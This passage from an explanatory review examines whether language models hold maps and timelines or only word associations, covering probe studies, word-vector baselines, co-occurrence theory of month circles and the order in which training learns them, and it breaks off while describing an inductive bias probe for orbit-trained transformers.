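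Not every change to a network's early input has a lasting effect. When Achille and colleagues turned the early images upside down instead of blurring them, the network recovered completely. Pure noise did less harm than blur, probably because the network learned nothing from noise but learned from blurred images to expect a world without fine detail. The lasting effects seem to depend on the fine texture of the early input rather than its arrangement.

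That suggests a network that first learned from lasting objects should adapt to teleporting ones fairly easily, because a ball that comes out from behind the wrong screen changes almost nothing about the edges and textures in a video. If chicks learned as networks do, they should have adapted too, but the chicks that grew up with teleporting objects ignored what they saw. Wood and colleagues speculated that a critical period might explain this. Training a network on both kinds of object, in each order, would test the prediction.

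## Do language models hold maps and timelines, or only word associations?

Anything language models encode about where Lagos is or when Cleopatra died comes from text alone. A model could arrange places by their real positions, as a map does, or it could encode only which words tend to appear with each name. In the second case, Polish towns would still end up close together because texts about them share Polish names, food and history. A linear probe could read rough coordinates from either kind of representation.

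### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark argue that language models hold maps and timelines. They compiled six lists of names with known positions or dates. The world list covers places whose Wikipedia pages had at least 5,000 views in three years. The historical list includes up to 350 of the best-known people who died in each decade between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They ran the names through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights and trained separate probes for each list. The table gives R² for unseen names when the probes use activity from 60% of the way through the layers. The nonlinear probe has an extra layer of 256 units.

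| List | Names | 7B, linear | 7B, nonlinear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
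| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

On every list, the largest model scored highest and the smallest lowest, with the 13-billion-parameter model in between. Within each model, scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered scores considerably.

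The nonlinear probe rarely did much better than the linear one, which Gurnee and Tegmark take as strong evidence that the models encode space and time linearly. This may not hold for smaller models. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) found that nonlinear probes consistently did better on GPT-Neo and DeBERTa, which have fewer than two billion weights each.

As described earlier, leaving out a country when training the probe more than doubled the error for its places. Leaving out a century raised the error in the largest model only from 0.115 to 0.119, where chance is 0.5, but the probe was still trained on the centuries on either side. In New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from chance. The probes transferred fairly well between kinds of place. Leaving out a whole kind, such as natural landmarks, raised the error from 0.113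 to 0.147, so the model seems to encode the locations of lakes and cities in much the same way.

Some single units track location, as the unit described earlier tracks release dates. When Gurnee and Tegmark set one of them to zero, all ten worst-predicted words, such as the code for a tropical savanna, came from passages about climate. For another unit, five of the ten were the word "Europe", in sentences such as one describing Mount Etna as among the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The model therefore uses these units, but for facts that whole regions share, which are the kind that word associations would provide.

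Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model". They don't claim a complete one, because a map alone can't predict how anything changes. Later work disputes their claim that the models have learned more than a huge collection of superficial statistics.

### What spelling gives away

The letters in a name can be enough to reveal a location. About a quarter of the names in the world list originally had a state or province attached, and Gurnee and Tegmark kept it in forms such as "Iowa's Dallas County". In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how well such clues predict the coordinates and dates, using only counts of two- to four-letter sequences and no language model. The R² was 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places, 0.60 for historical figures, and only 0.16 for songs, films and books.

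Garg then calculates how much of the remaining variation a probe accounts for:

share of the rest = (probe's R² − spelling's R²) / (1 − spelling's R²)

For world places, spelling alone scores 0.61 and the largest model scores 0.91, which closes 77% of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect score of 1. So spelling can't explain most of what the probe finds at that scale. In New York City, however, spelling alone scores 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The largest model's score of 0.36 is within that interval, and the smallest model's score of 0.22 is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that very large models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. The New York scores don't support this, because borough names and street numbers would be enough to produce them.

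### Averaging word vectors

Spelling is a weak baseline because it carries no information about how people use a word. Static word embeddings do carry this information, because an algorithm computes each word's vector from the words that occur near it. Researchers have long known that such statistics contain some geographic information. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) recovered the relative locations of cities from patterns of word use, and Liétard and colleagues (2021) found that three early language models predicted city coordinates no better than static vectors did. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that these studies used small models and only a few hundred cities, but they didn't test static vectors on their own lists.

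Barenholtz (2026) ran that test in *World Properties without World Models*. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, ignoring word order, and used the same kind of probe and the same split between training and test names. The table gives R² for three sets of published vectors and for the smallest Llama-2.

| Representation | World coordinates | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
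| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Static vectors thus reach more than half of Llama-2's score without a network processing the name. Nearby places and people of the same era appear in similar texts, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the maps and timelines in language models to simple correlations like these. Barenholtz looked for individual words whose similarity to a place name tracks the place's longitude. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and those of western places were closer to words for American universities and cities. None of these words states a coordinate, but the strongest correlations with longitude were around 0.45.

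Llama-2's own input vectors do no better than the static ones. Averaged over the tokens of a name, they gave scores of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death. Llama-2-7B's layers add about 0.3 to these scores by processing the name. In the earlier comparison with random layers, the trained layers of Pythia-160m, a model less than one-fortieth the size, added only a little to the word vectors.

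### The right country, or the right place in it?

To find out what the extra 0.3 consists of, Barenholtz compared each representation with a predictor that uses only a place's true country and guesses that country's average position. This predictor scores an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Because countries are mostly small compared with the distances between them, nearly all the variation lies between countries. A predictor that uses only the century of a person's death scores 1.00. A probe could therefore beat every score in the first table without correctly locating any town within its country.

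Barenholtz separately measured how well the probe predicts the arrangement of places within each country. He subtracted each country's average from both the true and the predicted positions, then correlated the remainders. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions capture this arrangement perfectly, and 0 that they don't capture it at all.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Within countries, latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Within centuries |
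|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| True country or century only | 0.96 / 0.97 | none | 1.00 | none |

Llama-2 is the best at locating places within countries, but it still does this poorly. Replacing each of its predictions with the average prediction for that country even raises R², from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Barenholtz concludes that the language model's advantage comes mostly from assigning names to the right country or century, which richer word associations could also achieve.

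This probably understates how much the models encode about the arrangement of places within countries. A probe trained on the whole world reduces its error very little by arranging towns within Belgium, so training does little to make it use that information. Barenholtz's own results support this. When he removed everything in Llama-2's activity that a linear formula could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the remainder, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. When he also removed what static vectors could explain, they fell to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of the within-country order remained. The same procedure for dates left a correlation of only 0.13, which is much weaker evidence of a fine-grained timeline.

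Gurnee and Tegmark's list of US places, which Barenholtz didn't analyse, supports the same conclusion. All these places are in one country, yet the probes reached an R² of 0.80 to 0.86, well above the 0.46 that spelling gives. But the argument about countries could also apply to states, so a fair test would subtract the state averages too.

### Vectors for places instead of words

Averaged word vectors are at a disadvantage unrelated to maps, because names can be ambiguous. The vector for "London" mixes the English capital with the city in Ontario, and a person's name may consist of two very common words. Llama-2 can use the whole name to identify the place or person.

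Barenholtz therefore also tested vectors for Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia2Vec algorithm gives each article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to it and on the articles it shares links with. The next table covers only the 89% of places and 63% of people with such vectors.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
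|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² for places and come within the margin of error of Llama-2's for dates. They have one advantage, because they start with the correct identity of each place, while a language model has to infer it. They were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the lists. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof that fixed associations can be enough for scores this high.

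Pythia and the article vectors have nearly the same R², but Pythia's typical error in kilometres is half as large. R² is based on squared errors, so one miss of 10,000 km counts as much as a hundred misses of 1,000 km. Pythia presumably places most names fairly well and a few very far from their true locations, while the article vectors misplace many by a moderate distance. Llama-2's median error is 758 km, less than a third of the article vectors' error.

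These results show that a high probe score doesn't prove that a map exists. They also support the view that much of the structure comes from the statistics of the data, since a much simpler model of text recovers it. But Barenholtz accepts that Llama-2's precision could come from a more refined use of word associations or from something different in kind, and that his comparisons can't fully separate the two. The largest model he tested also has only 7 billion weights, a tenth as many as Gurnee and Tegmark's largest.

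### Leaving out a continent

If a language model holds a map, a probe trained on some regions should also be able to locate places in others. Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth, for each continent in turn. Predictions from every representation were worse than guessing the average position. Llama-2 had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and GloVe had −0.52 and −0.89.

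The failure in longitude is weaker evidence against a map than it seems. Suppose a network stored every longitude perfectly, as a point on a circle with the coordinates cos(longitude) and sin(longitude). A linear probe trained on evenly spaced places from 20° west to 180° east would learn approximately

predicted longitude = 80° + 77° × sin(longitude − 80°)

This fits fairly well within that range, but Chicago, at 88° west, would come out at 64° east, in Central Asia, an error of 152 degrees. When Barenholtz left out the Americas, Llama-2's median error in longitude was also about 152 degrees. The exact match is a coincidence, but the example shows that even a model that represented the globe perfectly could fail this test.

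Latitude doesn't wrap around, so wraparound can't explain the errors in predicting it. When Europe was left out of the probe's training data, the median error for Llama-2 was 34 degrees of latitude, roughly the difference between London and Timbuktu, even though the data included places on other continents as far north as Europe. When Asia was left out, the error was only 6.5 degrees. Llama-2 may still encode latitude, but a linear probe trained on some continents can't reliably predict it on another.

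### Timelines that don't extend

The probe could estimate dates that fell between known periods, but not dates before the first or after the last. Barenholtz tested this by dividing the historical figures into five periods and leaving out each in turn. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2's median error was 97 years, close to the 101 years it averaged across all periods when none was left out. The error rose to 337 years for deaths after 1814 and 509 years for deaths before 1151. GloVe showed the same pattern with larger errors.

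Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found the same limit with a different method. They used commercial models that turn a text into a single vector, and instead of training a probe, they drew an axis between known examples. For time, they took pairs of early and late texts, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and added up the differences:

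axis = Σ (late text − early text)

The cosine similarity between this axis and another text's vector gives that text a score, and the scores put the texts in order. The researchers measured the accuracy of this order with Kendall's τ, the share of text pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, three pairs of examples gave a τ of 0.79 with a Voyage AI model and 0.59 with an OpenAI model, which means that about 90% and 80% of text pairs were in the right order.

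Feuerstein and colleagues then used daily averages of world news from May 2020 to October 2025. The method ordered days well when they fell between the examples, but not when they fell before or after them. The researchers conclude that the axis reflects how news content changed over a particular period, rather than time in general. An axis drawn from early 2020 to late 2021 might largely track the pandemic, and would then be of little use for ordering days in 2025. They mention shifting topics and jargon as possible explanations. In preliminary tests, the method still ordered the days when the researchers hid years, events and people's names.

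For places, the researchers used only the names and two pairs of examples. About 81% of pairs of places were in the right order from south to north, and 90% from west to east. Stonehenge and Machu Picchu landed close to their real positions, but the Statue of Liberty landed far from New York. The researchers suspect that its many replicas caused the error, or the ordinary words "statue" and "liberty". The second explanation would be the same weakness that averaged word vectors have.

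### Moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires

None of these comparisons shows whether a language model uses location when it answers a question. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-Neo a sentence that ends "is located in the country of" and changing the model's activity for the city's name. They changed the activity in 80 small steps so that the location their probe read from it moved towards or away from the city's true position.

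Moving it away reduced the share of correct countries almost to zero, while moving it closer raised the share by only 0.18 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already using its location information nearly as well as it could. Alternatively, 80 steps in the wrong direction may have been enough to disrupt any answer. In a related experiment, where a separate classifier predicted the country from the model's last layer, random changes had no effect on accuracy. That makes general disruption less likely, provided the random changes were as large as the others.

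In a more specific test with the same classifier, Chen and colleagues changed the activity for Tokyo so that the probe's reading moved towards Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the answer. General disruption wouldn't produce such an orderly shift, but a model with only a group label for South America could. A small move would be more informative. If the model has a map, shifting the probe's reading for a town in eastern France by 100 km should raise the scores for Germany or Switzerland relative to Spain's.

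The philosophy paper *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that Chen and colleagues should have defined success by how probable an answer is, rather than by whether it is true. A language model learns to continue text, so if most texts put a town in the wrong country, a model that uses its information well will repeat the mistake.

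### A cup above a table

A text can also describe an arrangement that no earlier text described. "The cup is above the table" and "The table is above the cup" contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical. Testing with such descriptions could therefore show more clearly than testing with city names whether a language model represents a scene or only associates words.

Tehenan and colleagues studied such sentences in a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion weights, using 61 household objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes identified the relation perfectly at all three layers they examined in detail. But each sentence states the relation outright, so a probe only needs to detect a word such as "above" and doesn't need any information about the objects' positions.

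If the model's directions for spatial relations combine as directions do in real space, the direction for "above and to the right" should be the sum of the directions for "above" and "right". In a plane chosen to capture most of the differences between the relations, the sum and the combined direction were on average 6 degrees apart. Across all 3,072 dimensions of the model's activity, they were 67 degrees apart. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so the resemblance is real, but the sum leaves out most of what the model encodes about the combined phrase.

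When Tehenan and colleagues steered the model towards a different relation, it output that relation in all 100 trials each for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in only 5 for "behind". The researchers suggest that "in front of" is harder to isolate because it spans several words, but that doesn't readily explain the much lower result for "behind", a single word.

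Even the perfect scores are ambiguous, because adding the direction for "below" might only make the model more likely to produce the word "below". Asking about the other object would help settle this. If the intervention makes the model represent the cup as below the table, the model should also answer that the table is above the cup.

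## Why do circles, timelines and maps form during language training, and in what order?

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives the shape of the maps and timelines in word vectors from counts of which words occur together. Months form a circle, years form a rippled curve and places form a curved sheet. A related theory of training predicts that the coarsest features of each shape form first.

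### From word counts to waves

Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur within 16 words of each other, counting closer pairs for more. If words occurred independently, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The theory starts from a table of relative deviations from this chance level:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

An entry is 0 if a pair occurs together as often as chance predicts, 1 if it occurs together three times as often as that, and −2 if it never occurs together.

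Word2vec, a standard algorithm for static word embeddings, in effect finds vectors whose dot products approximate this table. The vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they can't reproduce the whole table, and word2vec keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of values, one per word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. Its eigenvalue, λ, is the factor by which the multiplication scales it. Each eigenvector that word2vec keeps gives every word one coordinate, which is the word's value in the eigenvector multiplied by √λ.

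Now suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are. Write C(d) for the table entry of two months d months apart. The row for March is then the row for February shifted by one place. Multiplying this table by a wave that completes n cycles a year gives, for month i,

Σ C(d) cos(2πn(i + d)/12) = [Σ C(d) cos(2πnd/12)] × cos(2πni/12)

with both sums running over the separations d. The sine terms cancel because C(d) = C(−d). The result is the same wave times a fixed number, so the wave is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. A sine wave passes the same test with the same eigenvalue. For n = 1, the pair gives each month the coordinates cos(2πi/12) and sin(2πi/12), which are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle.

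### How large is each wave?

On Wikipedia, the entries for pairs of months fall roughly exponentially with their separation. If we scale the year to a length of 2, so that opposite months are 1 apart, the kernel is

C(Δx) = exp(−|Δx|/σ)

where σ is the separation over which an entry falls to 37%. For months, the theory adds up this kernel over repeated years, because January comes three months before April but also nine months after it. The size of each wave is then

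aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²), with kₙ = πn

where aₙ² is proportional to the variance of the month vectors along wave n. If σ is 0.5, or three months, a₁² is about 0.29, a₂² about 0.09 and a₃² about 0.04. The first wave carries some three times the variance of the second and more than half of the total, so a plot of the two largest components shows a circle. (The formula is exact only for infinitely many points. With twelve, the ratio is 2.9 instead of 3.1.) The second wave rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle when a third dimension is plotted.

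Years have two ends instead of wrapping around, which changes the permitted waves. The formula for aₙ² still applies, but the values of kₙ are no longer multiples of π. For odd n they satisfy

kₙ = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σkₙ)

and a similar equation covers even n. If σ is again 0.5, the first two values are 2.29 and 3.47, and the variances are 0.43 and 0.25. The first wave runs broadly from the earliest years to the latest, while the second separates the middle from both ends. Together they form a horseshoe, and the smaller waves add ripples.

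This also explains why a linear probe can read dates from such a curve. The probe adds up waves, and a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. In this example, the first wave alone accounts for 92% of the variance in the year, so a probe can score very well using only the broadest component of a timeline, without any fine detail. Maps require more components. The theory guarantees that the squared error of a probe using r components falls at least as fast as 1/r for a timeline, but only 1/√r for a map. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

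Places are unevenly spaced, so the theory has no formula for their waves. For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed an exponential kernel that depends only on distance and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues vary slowly across the country.

### How well do real vectors match?

The researchers compared these predictions with word embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The shapes match closely for months and years. The agreement for states is good but only qualitative, because the researchers chose the kernel's settings by eye. Several of the deviations have identifiable causes:

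| Concept | Predicted shape | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Months | Circle, or saddle in three dimensions | "May" is out of place in word embeddings because it is also a verb |
| Years | Horseshoe with ripples | The curve from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars; Gemma gives similar activity to years with the same last digits |
| US states | Curved sheet | Gemma's largest component separates names of one token from names of two |

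Both of Gemma's deviations occur because its input format splits years into digits and some names into several tokens. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, Gemma moves the word into its place on the circle over successive layers, which static vectors can't do. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. Its simplest version assumes that no eigenvalue is negative, but about half of the eigenvalues from Wikipedia are negative.

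### When no two months occur together

The circle of months can form without the table's information about pairs of months. The researchers set all the entries for those pairs to zero, the chance level, and computed new vectors with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors nearly matched the erased entries. The paper describes this as removing every sentence that contains two months, but the experiment removed less than that, because it kept all the other counts from those sentences.

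The circle survives because the seasons affect many other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers prove that the circle is robust if many seasonal words share the same yearly pattern. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing 144 entries hardly affects them. The limited number of dimensions also helps, because it prevents the vectors from fitting every local exception.

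### A ring or seven points?

The theory gives positions to words, not to moments in time. This matters for weekdays, which form a ring in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, according to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). If the ring represented the week continuously, a point between Monday and Tuesday should mean something like Monday night.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. At an early layer, they moved the activity for a weekday around the ring in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between, as it would if the days were seven separate states. They also tried 22 different hours in sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday". The hour shifted the day's position by at most 6 degrees along the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases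 unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much.

Llama encodes the hour almost entirely in a direction separate from the ring. When Gupta and colleagues moved Wednesday around the ring, the model's predicted departure time for a train hardly changed. When they moved it along the hour direction, the prediction changed by one or two hours.

These results fit the co-occurrence theory quite well, since text has names for the seven days of the week but none for the points in between. Every date in the year does have a name, and when *Symmetry in language statistics* treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, the vectors for all 365 dates filled in a closed curve.

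### Why large waves come first

The eigenvectors describe where training ends. The order in which they appear depends on how gradient descent gets there. Take the smallest possible two-layer network, which multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and should learn to multiply it by s. The slope for u is proportional to v, and the slope for v is proportional to u. If both start near zero, neither changes much at first. If they are equal, their product p = uv grows at the rate

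2p(s − p)

p grows slowly while it is small, then nearly exponentially, then slowly again as it approaches s. A larger s makes the rise start sooner. With only one weight, the rate would be s − w, and every target would take about the same time to learn.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, proved that larger linear networks behave in this way too. Each component of the relation between inputs and outputs grows independently, and one of strength s takes a time of about

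(τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the overall pace and ε is the component's small starting value. The smaller the starting value, the longer the wait compared with the rise itself, so a smooth process can look like a jump. For networks trained in discrete steps, *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019) confirms that a single layer does not learn its components in sequence when it starts near zero.

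The rolling-ball formula also had a single layer, but it learned place long before motion because its inputs had very different variances. Saxe and colleagues assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, so the sequence in their network comes from its depth and the strengths of the patterns in the data.

Their networks also made systematic errors. One network learned the properties of four living things, such as whether they move, fly or have bark. It separated animals from plants before it separated birds from fish, which agrees with Mandler's finding that infants form broad concepts before narrow ones. Between the two separations, its prediction that a salmon can fly rose, and later it fell. Children hold comparable false beliefs, for example that worms have bones. A single-layer network never makes this kind of error, because each of its predictions moves steadily towards the right answer.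 The salmon error is more like a stage than a rising test score is, because the network applies what it has learned about animals to every animal.

### The circle before the saddle

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, extended this mathematics to word embeddings. They replaced word2vec's loss with a close approximation and chose weights for the word pairs so that every pair counts equally. Training then minimises, apart from constants,

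‖WWᵀ − M‖²

where the rows of W are the word vectors and M is the co-occurrence table. The vectors learn one eigenvector after another, and each reaches half its final variance at about

time = (1/λ) × ln(λ / starting variance)

For a vocabulary of only the twelve months, with σ = 0.5 and a starting variance of 0.0001, this gives the following times in arbitrary units:

| Component | Eigenvalue | Time | What it adds |
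|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.06 | 1.8 | A vector that all months share |
| One cycle a year | 1.79 | 5.5 | The circle |
| Two cycles a year | 0.61 | 14.3 | The saddle |
| Three cycles a year | 0.32 | 25.1 | Finer bends |

When the circle has reached half its final variance, the saddle has reached only about 0.5% of its own. If training started from a variance of 0.1, the saddle would have reached about a third by then, and the steps would blur together. Whether the steps are visible therefore depends on the size of the starting weights.

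A model's answers also need not improve with each step in its vectors. If a model with these vectors were asked which of two months is nearer to March, it would answer at random at first and correctly once the circle stood out from the random starting values. The later components would hardly change its answers.

The three largest components of word2vec's Wikipedia vectors mainly reflect people's names, government and geography. The geography component includes words such as "adjacent", "bay" and "road", so if the theory is right, broad spatial vocabulary is among the first things word2vec learns. The theory also implies that a half-trained embedding resembles a finished one with fewer dimensions. *Symmetry in language statistics* found that word vectors with few dimensions reflect the map of US states more faithfully than those with many. The map might therefore be clearest partway through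 training, before later components add information unrelated to geography.

### Proofs and observations

The mathematical results cover much simpler systems than a transformer:

| Result | Simple models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Months form a circle and years a horseshoe | Proved for word embeddings, if co-occurrence depends only on separation | Observed in Gemma 2 2B |
| The circle survives without pairs of months | Proved for a large seasonal vocabulary, observed with Wikipedia | A prediction |
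| Large components form first, in steps | Proved for two-layer linear networks that start near zero | A prediction for months, years and places |

Even for word embeddings, the last result is only partly proven. Karkada and colleagues prove it for starting vectors that already line up with the eigenvectors. For small random starting vectors, they give an argument that they expect could be made rigorous. Ordinary word2vec follows the predicted sequence closely, though its components mix slightly during training. When word pairs are weighted unequally, the researchers generally can't solve the training dynamics.

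Language models differ from these systems in their loss as well as their layers. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that the exact solutions require a squared loss, unrelated inputs and small starting weights, whereas language models usually train on the negative log-likelihood. The best reason to expect a similar order in transformers is indirect. In experiments cited by *Symmetry in language statistics*, transformers learned which pairs of tokens occur together before they learned patterns of several tokens, and the circle and the map need only the pairs.

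### What checkpoints show

The clearest evidence about time concepts comes from OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) tracked the geometry of numbers, number words, ordinals, months and hours across the model's training checkpoints. This geometry reached half its final strength by 21 billion tokens. The model's ability to step through the same concepts, as in "three months after March", reached half its final strength only after 84 or 630 billion tokens, depending on the concept.

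The gap is probably too large to come from the choice of threshold, because the ability took at least 4 to 30 times as much text. It resembles the delay between probes and answers that He and colleagues found for grammar. Older models show the same gap at the end of training. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found that GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months but fails at calendar arithmetic.

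Hong and colleagues then tested whether the geometry helps a model to learn. They trained small language models from scratch with a second loss that pulled the activity for each number towards its own point on a helix. The helix combined a straight line with circles of periods such as 10 and 100. In a model with 53 million weights, the added loss raised accuracy on unseen additions, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. A helix with the numbers in the wrong places gave no benefit.

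The pull worked best between 5% and 40% of training, and accuracy was 18 points lower when it lasted throughout training. The benefit also depended on the input format. These models received every number up to 999 as a single token, so they had to learn to separate tens and units. Models given separate digits learned about as fast as single-token models did with the best version of the pull. Adding the helix helped them little, because their input already contained the structure that the helix supplied to the single-token models.

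None of this shows whether the circle of months formed smoothly or in steps. The earliest OLMo-2 checkpoint in these experiments came after 9 billion tokens, and by 21 billion the geometry was already half formed. Other studies have similar gaps, either in time or in subject:

- *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) follows OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia models at intervals of roughly 20 billion tokens, which would miss most of the circle's early growth.
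- *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds three phases in OLMo-2 and Pythia, but measures the shape of their activity as a whole, not that of months or places.
- *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) repeats Gurnee and Tegmark's place probes on models of many sizes, which doesn't reveal the order of learning within one model.
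- Müller-Eberstein and colleagues sampled BERT's early training densely, but for language tasks. The closest of these to places and dates was recognising names, which rose smoothly and was still improving after 100,000 steps.

Pythia's public checkpoints start early enough to test the theory directly. At each checkpoint, researchers could measure the one-cycle and two-cycle components of the month vectors and the broad and fine components of a map. The theory predicts that the one-cycle and broad components grow first. If all the components grew together, depth and small starting weights would not have the effect in transformers that they have in linear networks.

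### The same waves in different networks

The best comparison of architectures is in how they represent numbers. Language models represent numbers with waves whose periods include 2, 5 and 10, so numbers with the same last digit have similar representations. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds the same dominant frequencies in language models from different families. But those families mostly share one basic design and are trained on similar text.

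*Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares more varied models: transformers, two kinds of recurrent network and static word embeddings. Nearly all of them develop the same set of frequencies. Static embeddings have no attention, memory or processing of word order, so the frequencies don't require any of these. This supports the account that the statistics of the data determine the result, at least for the frequencies.

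After the networks were trained on the same 10 billion tokens, a linear probe could sort numbers by their remainders (their last digits, for example) in transformers and linear recurrent networks. In LSTMs, an older recurrent design, the waves were even stronger, but the probe scored at chance. This can happen because a wave that repeats every ten numbers can be strong on average even when the representations of numbers with different last digits overlap. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, made the remainders readable in LSTMs too. The optimiser also affected how well the probe did, but not which frequencies appeared.

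Prompts affect the geometry less than the training data does. *ICLR* (2025) gave a trained language model prompts in which the weekdays followed a scrambled order. The new order appeared in the model's activity, but only in smaller components. In the two largest components, the weekdays still formed a ring in calendar order.

A circle of months in a new language model is weak evidence about its architecture, because almost any system that learns which words occur together will learn the circle from text. It is also weak evidence that the model can calculate with months, since GPT-2 has the circle but can't do the calculations. Tests of what architecture contributes need to measure whether the model can separate neighbouring values, how soon it does so, and whether it can use them in a calculation.

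## Which design choices decide whether a network learns Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces?

Planetary orbits are a better test of architecture than the circle of months, because there are two accurate ways to describe them. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force towards the sun that weakens with the square of the distance. Both predict where a planet will be, but Newton's description also applies to problems that don't involve ellipses. Recent experiments suggest that a network's input format and how much of an orbit's history it can use affect which description it learns.

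### Accurate orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence lists the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months. To turn these positions into tokens, the researchers divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins. The network treats each bin as a separate word.

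On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A rule that repeats the planet's last position had about 6,000 times the network's squared error one step ahead and about 1,000 times its squared error a hundred steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

To find out whether the network had learned more than the shapes of orbits, Vafa's team looked at how it learns new tasks. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples of a related task to generalise in a Newtonian way. Their inductive bias probe tests this in four steps:

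1. Choose the state, meaning the facts that determine what happens next. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task, which means continuing its training on a few examples.
4. Compare the copies' answers on new inputs.

Many functions fit a few examples, so the new inputs have no single correct answer. The probe instead checks whether the copies treat inputs in the same state alike. Suppose a walker starts at the left end of a row of five squares. The moves "right, right, left" and "right" both lead to the second square, so a network that tracks the walker should give both sequences the same answer on any task that depends only on the square. There are two scores:

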